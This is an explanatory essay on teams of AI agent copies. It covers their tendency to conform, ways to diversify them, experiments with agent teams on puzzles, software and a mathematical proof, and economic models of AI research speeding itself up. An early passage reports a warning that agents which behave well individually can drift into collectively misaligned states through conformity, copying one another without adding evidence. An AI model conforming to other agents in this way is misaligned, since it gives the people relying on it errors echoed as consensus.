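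A tendency to agree is useful when any choice will do as long as every copy makes the same one, such as the format for a shared file. It does harm when there is a right answer and the first few copies get it wrong, because later copies may follow them without adding new evidence. The owner can avoid this by collecting each copy's answer before showing it the others. People in the brainstorming experiments likewise did better when they worked separately first. De Marzo also warned that agents that behave well individually could settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity" (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). But he said the study had not shown that agents can work together on complex tasks. Its agents never had to divide a job or resist a mistaken majority.

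### Making copies differ

Trammell argues that today's AI instances are severely limited in what they can discover together because they are so alike. He writes that this would hold even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, since quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. Suppose Einstein's way of thinking has a 30% chance of solving a problem. A hundred copies that all think the same way still have a 30% chance between them. Adding one Bohr, with an independent 20% chance, raises the total to 44%.

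Language models seem to produce similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models the same 100 open-ended questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

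Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same question will look similar. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after this correction. Neither study compared the models with people, but Kim and colleagues cite one that did, which found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

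When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. A research team that favoured one idea this strongly would leave many others untried. If 100 copies each picked one of 100 approaches at random, together they would try about 63. If each had an 80% chance of picking the same favourite and otherwise picked at random from the rest, they would try only about 19. An owner who could list all the approaches could assign one to each copy, but researchers often don't have such a list.

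Trammell answers his own objection by arguing that neural networks are much easier to change than brains, so developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. The evidence so far is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues made answers to open-ended questions more diverse just by changing the prompt. But in Kohli's test, neither different prompts nor added randomness changed the correlation between errors much. Prompts may therefore help copies produce different ideas without helping them notice one another's mistakes.

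Choosing models that differ from one another works somewhat better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and made the panels slightly more accurate, even though the judges they removed ranked among the top six and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Hanson similarly expects employers of ems to choose teams whose members think differently and draw on different information.

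Variety is most useful when someone can recognise a right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote got only 84.3%, because models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong answer. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A reliable checker, of the kind Lean provides for mathematical proofs, could pick out the right answer even when most models were wrong.

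Using different models would bring back some of the coordination problems that identical copies avoid. The models could not hand over their working memory directly, and they would be more likely to misunderstand one another. A developer might therefore use different models to propose plans and check results, and identical copies to do the work in between.

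## Experiments and large projects with teams of AI agents

The simplest way to use many copies of a model is to give them all the same task, let them work separately and keep the best result. The copies don't communicate, so this is a useful baseline for judging whether a team with the same number of agents gains anything from working together.

### Independent attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

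1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

While success is unlikely, ten times as many attempts make it nearly ten times as likely. Returns shrink only when success is already probable.

A model's average success rate can be a poor guide to how many problems it will solve with repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of problems at the first attempt. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. But if it has a 50% chance on one problem in 50 and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts will solve only 2%. The second case is plausible, because in METR's repeated runs GPT-5 failed all six attempts on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

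Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and an automatic check accepts every right answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right only about half the time, however many attempts the agents make. If the check accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right about 91% of the time.

For tasks that have a score instead of a right answer, the returns to separate attempts diminish sooner. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts has an expected score of

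μ + a(N)σ,

where a(N) is 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that returns from adding agents diminish quickly in practice. They chose 12 tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, and gave each task to about 100 separate agents for 12 hours. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Fifty agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 agents did.

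### Agents that share what they find

Agents that work separately can't build on one another's discoveries. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by letting identical agents post their results, failures and code in a shared directory. The agents had no manager or assigned roles. Each had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's only after seeing clearly better results from it.

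The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a limited number of moves per level.

| Agents | Games finished by separate agents | Games finished by a team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team of three matched about four times as many separate agents, and a team of five matched between six and seven times as many. Teams wrote nearly twice as much text as the same number of separate agents, but separate agents would have needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to match their results.

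The gains came from very few games. Teams of five finished only four of the 25 even once. On one of those four, teams of five reached the end in 65% of trials, while none of 64 separate agents did. A single agent may still have had a small chance of finishing. If that chance were 4.5%, 64 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20, and at least one of five separate agents would finish in 21% of trials, about a third of the team's rate.

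Agents also helped one another in a second test, where they had to write a program that packs irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 60 separate agents filled 88.3% of the space on average, and the best of 20 teams of three filled 94.5%. Both methods used 60 agents for three hours. The best previously published result was 89.4%.

In the winning team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code, and then made the program try every orientation of each piece. A third agent improved the rule by counting the walls of the box as occupied squares. Other teams had considered the same search but ran into the time limit.

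The agents could tell at once from the packing program's score whether a change had helped. By contrast, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents can't reliably tell which of two partial solutions is better. Park and colleagues found that a team of two did better there than one agent, but no better than two agents working separately.

Each team member also needed enough compute to explore. When the researchers gave each of five agents a fifth of the usual number of moves, the team did worse than a single agent with the full number. In the game that no agent working separately had finished, these teams never got past the first level.

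### Teams on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied this situation more widely by testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave teams the same total compute as a single agent. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately and pooled their outputs. Others had a coordinator, let the agents talk directly to one another, or did both.

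| Task | Kind of team | Performance compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | With a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | Agents talk directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can study a company's sales while another studies its debts, but in the planning game each step has to fit the steps before it. If five agents share a budget of 100,000 tokens, each has at most 20,000 for reading the situation, thinking and writing messages, so no agent can follow the whole plan as closely as a single agent with the full budget could.

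Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Part of this pattern comes from measuring gains as a percentage of the single agent's score. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time can improve by at most two-thirds, so a gain of 80.8% is possible only on tasks that one agent often fails. This limit explains why the gains shrink, but not why they become losses. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination overhead.

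By the researchers' measure, errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams that pooled their agents' separate outputs unchecked, compared with 4.4-fold in teams whose coordinator checked the work first. Pooling unchecked outputs is very different from scoring many attempts and keeping the best, though the agents work separately in both cases.

These results give a developer some help in choosing a team. The researchers' formula explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it.

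The models may also have worked poorly in teams because of their training. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews summarised by Understanding AI that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents distracted them. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach goals together. Experiments with older models may therefore understate what teams of newer models can do.

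### How many agents to put in a team

Several studies from 2026 report that teams stop improving, or get worse, beyond a certain size. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions for three rounds. Each copy read everything written so far before it replied. Small models generally did worse as more copies joined, while the accuracy of large models often rose and then fell. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B got 61% right with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers added filler to make all the discussions equally long, so longer text can't explain the fall.

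The evidence for this peak is weak. Each percentage comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the fall from four copies to eight is only four answers out of 51. The models date from 2024, and an exam question contains little work for a group to divide.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on web development and put the most efficient team size at about eight. They measured efficiency by the number of tokens per agent, which was lowest at around eight agents on most tasks, while the total number of tokens kept rising with team size. This is an odd measure because it can improve while the total cost rises. If one agent builds a website with 100,000 tokens and eight agents build the same website with 400,000, tokens per agent halve but the website costs four times as much. The measure also ignores quality and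 speed, so it doesn't show which team size is best for a developer.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of the work as well as its cost. They gave agents 200 finished programs with their documentation but without the source code. The agents had to work out how each program behaved and write one that behaved the same way. A lead agent could delegate planning, writing or testing to worker agents.

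Teams produced better programs than single agents, but they cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer. When the lead had to wait for its workers, the team took more than three times as long as a single agent. Letting the lead keep working saved time, but a lead given only brief instructions often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did.

The best number of workers depended on what they did. Each team had a lead running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 to 16 workers running on Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. When the workers did the planning, two improved the score by 3.2% and sixteen improved it by 7.1%, so eight times as many workers brought a little over twice the gain. When they did the writing and testing, having more than four brought no further improvement.

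Extra workers improved planning because each could investigate a different part of the unknown program and report something new. Extra writers split the code into more files, which the lead then had to fit together, and extra testers found little that the others had missed. On another set of tasks, where the agents received the program's layout in advance, extra workers helped most with writing. In both cases, they helped most with the stage that was delaying the rest.

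To find the best way to use 100 agents, Wang and colleagues compared 100 working separately, ten teams of ten, and a single team of 100. Team members shared an online forum and could read one another's notes at any time. A program picked the best result, as before.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. On the four tasks that one team of 100 also attempted, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. The team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks, and worse than the best of 100 separate agents on two of them.

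The formula for the best of N attempts explains most of this. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 is about 82. A team of ten scored 79.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten teams is about 92. Grouping 100 agents into teams of ten cuts the number of attempts from 100 to ten, which lowers the expected best score by only about one standard deviation, while teamwork raised the average by more than two. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from picking the best of several.

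Large teams also lose variety. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team improve a good idea quickly, but in a large team it leaves many agents working on the same idea. The size of the effect is uncertain because Wang and colleagues ran each large team only one to five times. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only unread posts and the newest ones, so a better forum might have helped.

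### Dividing one large job

In these experiments, any team member could submit a complete solution. Large software projects are different because many parts have to work together. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, tried to build such projects with agents of equal rank. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same one. Agents often held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Even when the locks worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. By Amdahl's law, twenty workers would be that slow if more than a third of the job had to be done one step at a time.

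Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler rule: an agent's change to the file failed if another agent had changed the file first. This was more reliable, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the whole project.

The company's next system divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners studied the program and created tasks, and could appoint more planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without coordinating with the others. Hundreds of workers could then contribute to the same program with few conflicts. In about a week, they wrote more than a million lines of code for a new web browser.

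The agents kept working together through a million lines of code, but the line count doesn't measure how much of their work was useful. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes another large project, in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code people write, in this case in C, into instructions for a chip. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and their supervisor had to assign one agent to merge the duplicates.

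The work was easy to divide at first because the compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could choose a different failing one. Later, each agent could work on getting a different small program to compile. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), which was one giant task. Every agent met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

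Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that was known to work. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files.

After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of chip. The work cost just under $20,000. The compiler still needed GCC for one step on one of the chips, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. By the end, adding new features often broke existing ones.

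Carlini, not the agents, found the way to divide the kernel problem, and he could do so only because a working compiler already existed. A team building something entirely new has no such reference to compare its work with.

Cursor's experience seems to contradict another of Wang and colleagues' results. When they replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, the managed teams did worse on three tasks than both ordinary teams and agents working separately. On a groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about one another's findings only through it.

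The difference is probably due to the kind of task. Wang and colleagues needed one good solution, which any agent could find and the others could copy. Cursor needed thousands of different pieces that fitted together, so somebody had to decide what the pieces were. Cursor also had the problem of an overloaded manager. It had assigned an agent to check and combine the others' work, but removed that agent after finding that it caused more delays than it prevented.

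In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 hard problems from recent mathematics and found further evidence that structure matters.

| Organisation | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| A team of four | 57% |
| Work divided into phases | 78% |

An ordinary team tended to settle on one line of reasoning. The phased system first explored alternatives, then had a team check each promising answer. The differences are large, but each step in the table amounts to only about five problems. On a separate set of programming tasks, the researchers compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten divided into separate teams. Which structure was better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 points.

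### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest well-documented team worked on the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down when the motion starts smoothly. It was one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents solved it in September.

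OpenAI first set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Agents could send messages only within their own group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity.

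Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 found a proof that the motion can break down. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

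The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have written 13 million tokens, or 41 a second, which is a normal speed for a single instance. Each would have sent a message about every 20 minutes. One instance writing at that speed would need about a hundred years to write as much.

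OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a more capable internal model whose running costs are not public, but Willison's estimate is consistent with the executives' figure.

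The run shows that 10,000 agents can work successfully on one hard problem, but not that the problem needed so many. OpenAI did not test a smaller group for comparison, and it switched the agents to an improved version of the model partway through. Staff also made some of the most important decisions, such as which problem to concentrate on. The method resembled the arrangement that worked best in the smaller experiments. Working in separate groups kept the agents' approaches varied, and the groups shared their best findings later.

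### When teams gain speed and when they gain ability

A team of AI agents may only do a job faster than one agent could, or it may do a job that one agent would fail at however long it worked. Researchers can tell which is true by giving one agent, or a smaller team, more time.

The gain from very large teams seems to be mostly speed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of different sizes, and Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought by far the largest improvement. A team of 100 did much better than teams of 10 or 30 when each had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. Speed was probably also the main gain in the early work on the compiler, because one agent could have fixed the failing tests one after another.

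Small teams can also do better than a single agent with the same amount of compute. In Wang and colleagues' machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.0 on average after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that worked together for six hours, using as much compute as the twelve-hour run, scored about five points more.

Park and colleagues gave single agents even more time. In the game that no separate agent had finished, an agent with five times the usual moves still did far worse than a team of five. On the packing problem, they let 12 single agents run for up to 72 hours each. The best filled 89.1% of the space, less than the 94.5% that the best team of three had filled in three hours. The 12 agents had a total of up to 864 hours of working time, compared with 180 for all 20 teams. But the better of two teams of four, given up to 72 hours, filled only 91.0%, so luck played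 a large part in the record.

A single agent may stop improving because it keeps refining its first idea, or because its working memory fills up with old attempts. A teammate starts with an empty memory and reads only a short note about what worked. If teams help for this reason, a developer might get some of the same benefit from a single agent by replacing it every few hours with a fresh copy that reads its predecessor's notes. Cursor found that its agents needed to be restarted regularly, and Carlini's agents began each session with no memory except the files that earlier sessions had left. A fair test of teamwork would therefore compare a team with a series of fresh agents given the same total compute.

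Teams can gain ability in at least two other ways. If a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, making more attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If a job involves more information than one agent can take into account, a team can divide the reading, as the planners did in Samway and colleagues' experiment. Both methods fail if the job requires an idea that none of the agents has.

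In practice, a large enough gain in speed can look like a gain in ability. If one instance could have solved Navier–Stokes in a hundred years, the 10,000 agents added only speed. But nobody would have paid to run one instance for a century, and a better model would have replaced it long before it finished.

### More agents or a better model

Brown, who has been the public face of OpenAI's work on teams of agents, credited the proof mostly to the new model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried this because running thousands of agents is expensive.

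His view deserves some weight, because he has seen the company's unpublished results and has no obvious reason to play down his own field. But it is hard to divide the credit between the model and the number of agents, because the result may have needed both. A much weaker model might never have found the proof even with 10,000 agents, and a single agent running the new model would probably not have given OpenAI a proof within a week.

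Other experiments also suggest that a better model is often worth more than a team. In Samway and colleagues' study, a team with a mid-priced lead and cheap workers scored 10.3% lower than the most expensive model working alone. Replacing only the lead with that model raised the team's score by 15.4%.

Teams of cheap agents sometimes outperform more expensive agents for the same total cost. Wang and colleagues compared teams of the small Qwen model with five separate agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the teams did better on four of eight tasks. On a task in formalising mathematics, one Sol agent beat one team of ten. But eight teams, which together cost as much as five Sol agents, scored 52.0 against the Sol agents' 47.9. Running more Sol agents added little because their results were all similar, whereas the teams' scores varied widely and the best of eight was much better than the average.

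The advantage of teams over separate agents may not last long, because models improve quickly. In Park and colleagues' experiment, teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents finished 8% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, more than three times as many as five agents working separately. By the time the result came out, newer models such as GPT-6 Astra could already succeed at the games easily.

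## When the copies do AI research

AI research produced the newer models that overtook those teams, and agents can do AI research too. If they take over most of it, better software gives a company more or better researchers, who then improve the software further. This software feedback loop speeds up only if the added researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

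### A model of the feedback loop

Forecasters usually model the loop with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let L be the number of researchers. In the version that Ord sets out, software improves at a percentage rate of

k L^λ S^(−β).

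The constant k sets the starting pace. The exponent λ determines how the pace rises with the number of researchers working at once, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once the software is four times better, it improves at half the pace unless the company adds researchers.

| λ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
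| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 126 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times |

When λ is low, finishing a project sooner also takes more total labour. At λ = 0.5, a hundred researchers finish a project in a tenth of the time one would need, but they do ten times as much work in total.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, L depends on S. Software that needs half the compute lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to S and the growth rate is proportional to

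S^(λ−β).

Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take very different lengths of time:

| λ − β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 21 months | 10 years |

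With λ − β = 0.2, S becomes infinite in the equation after about four years. Ord's objection to such infinities applies here too, because a new generation of software takes some minimum time to build. As an extreme case, suppose λ − β is 1, S starts at 1, and S initially grows at 100% per half-year. If the improvements compound continuously, S is infinite after six months. If each new model takes six months to build, S grows enormously but stays finite, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years.

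Ord also points out that this models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because S counts how many researchers of fixed ability the company can run. The company could also use better software to make each researcher more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought more progress. Ord therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### Estimates of the returns

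Forecasters can tell whether λ is larger than β without measuring either. If software has improved at a steady pace, growth in the number of researchers must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find. If researchers doubled every year while software doubled every six months, then 2^λ = 4^β, so λ is twice β. In general, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

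Eth and Davidson used this method in their 2025 report for Forethought. They judged that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubled about every six months, and found that this probably outpaced the growth in research effort. Their result favours acceleration, but it depends heavily on how fast software has improved. If research effort doubled every year, the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small models would give a ratio of 0.65. The threefold gain in Epoch AI's 2024 study would give 1.6, and the tenfold gain in its 2026 best guess would give 3.3. Compute for experiments also grew over those years, so attributing all the progress to researchers overstates their productivity.

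Davidson and Houlden adjusted the ratio for limited compute and for AI that becomes more capable over time. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

With a ratio of 1.2, progress accelerates only gently. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, so the pace doubles only after a thousandfold improvement. Most of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from the initial jump in research labour. They imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this 900-fold increase in labour to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. That median corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3 on labour, which is lower than most estimates of λ because it also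 reflects the fixed supply of compute.

In their model, software accounts for about half of recent AI progress, so eight years of software progress counts as four years of AI progress. They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

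Other forecasts use very different values of λ. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Naam says that Chan and colleagues assume doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.4. In a post quoted by Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Ord estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which he describes as very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams.

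| Source | Exponent on labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, as Naam reports them | 1.4 | About 14,000 times |
| Eth and Davidson's example | 1 | 1,000 times |
| Ord, for teams of agents | 0.5 to 0.7 | 32 to 126 times |
| Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up, with fixed compute | 0.3 | About 8 times |

An exponent above 1 is hard to defend for identical copies, which tend to have the same ideas. It would make more sense if "research labour" also covered an increase in the researchers' ability. Ord's range has the advantage of describing real teams of agents, and it could rise as companies get better at training agents to work together. Understanding AI adds that teams have helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress, as they often can in AI research.

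The value of λ for AI also determines whether a ratio measured on human researchers still applies. Suppose the ratio for people is 1.2 because λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. When AI takes over, β stays at 0.5 because the ideas are equally hard to find whoever looks for them. If teams of agents have a λ of 0.7, the ratio rises to 1.4 and progress accelerates faster. If their λ is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1 and progress doesn't accelerate. These two values of λ are the ends of Ord's range.

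Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect teams of agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. At λ = 0.6, a threefold speed-up takes about six times as much labour, and a hundredfold speed-up takes about 2,200 times as much.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with a low λ, the standard model lets progress reach any speed if there are enough researchers. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

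Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. At any time, a company can use only as much labour as its technology for dividing, coordinating and combining work can absorb, and any further researchers add nothing. Agent teams are an example of this technology, because they let one project use more compute at once. Raising the ceiling is itself a research problem. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

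- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour. The standard model's conclusions still hold.
- The ceiling rises more slowly than the supply of labour, but still fast enough for progress to accelerate. The explosion happens, but takes longer.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

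In a simplified version of the model, usable labour grows as S^q, where q is 1 if the ceiling keeps up with the supply of labour, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λq−β). With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in software makes progress four times as fast if q is 1, about twice as fast if q is 0.85, and no faster if q is 0.71. A fairly small shortfall in coordination is therefore enough to stop the acceleration.

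More chips don't remove the need for coordination, because researchers still have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. A company couldn't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a store of every possible version, built with today's technology, would be far too big for light to cross within the age of the universe.

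The better reply is that the number of agents that can usefully work together has risen quickly so far. Cursor at first wasted most of a team of twenty agents, then made use of hundreds just by reorganising the work, without any new kind of chip. But this was on a software project that could be divided into thousands of pieces, and nobody knows whether AI research can be divided as easily.

Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent an intelligence explosion, or even delay one. Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by giving each AI better judgement about what to study. He also mentions that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found rival companies, which some economic models treat as a large benefit. To measure the ceiling, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such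 as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for their experiments to run.

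How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists often write the combined research input as

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where C is compute for experiments and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). A high elasticity means that researchers can make up for scarce compute, perhaps by planning experiments more carefully. A low one means that they can't. The table starts from L = C = 1 and increases only the labour.

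| Elasticity | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding researchers could at most double the research input, so the feedback loop would soon die out whatever the value of λ. At an elasticity of 2, scarce compute would slow the loop but not stop it.

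Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, the elasticity is above 1, which makes labour and compute substitutes. In their other model, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models, it is below 1. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small tests are informative, a growing cluster can run ever more of them, but if a test has to be nearly as large as the newest model, the number of tests hardly rises. Data from four companies over eleven years is too limited to show which assumption is right.

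Davidson and Houlden assume that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. Labour then has an exponent of α and compute has 1 − α, so with fixed compute the exponent on labour falls from λ to λα. With λ at 0.7 and α at 0.5, progress accelerates only if β is below 0.35.

A survey by OpenAI gives a rough idea of α. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team would be equally willing to lose either, then 0.6^α = 0.7^(1−α), which makes α about 0.41. By this estimate, compute matters somewhat more than labour. The estimate deserves little weight because it combines the medians of two hypothetical questions, but it suggests that researchers see compute as scarce.

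OpenAI's use of its chips in August 2026 suggests the same. New security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and within a week the computing capacity assigned to training them fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

Forethought's report responds to the compute objection by arguing that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for researchers. If a doubling of S lets a company run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs to R double, and R doubles whatever the elasticity. This argument works for tests of a fixed size but not for full-scale tests. A company that trains more efficiently usually uses the saved compute to train a better model, so the largest run still fills the cluster for months.

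That leaves training time. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of enlarging the models. Davidson and Houlden simulated this trade-off and still found that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been.

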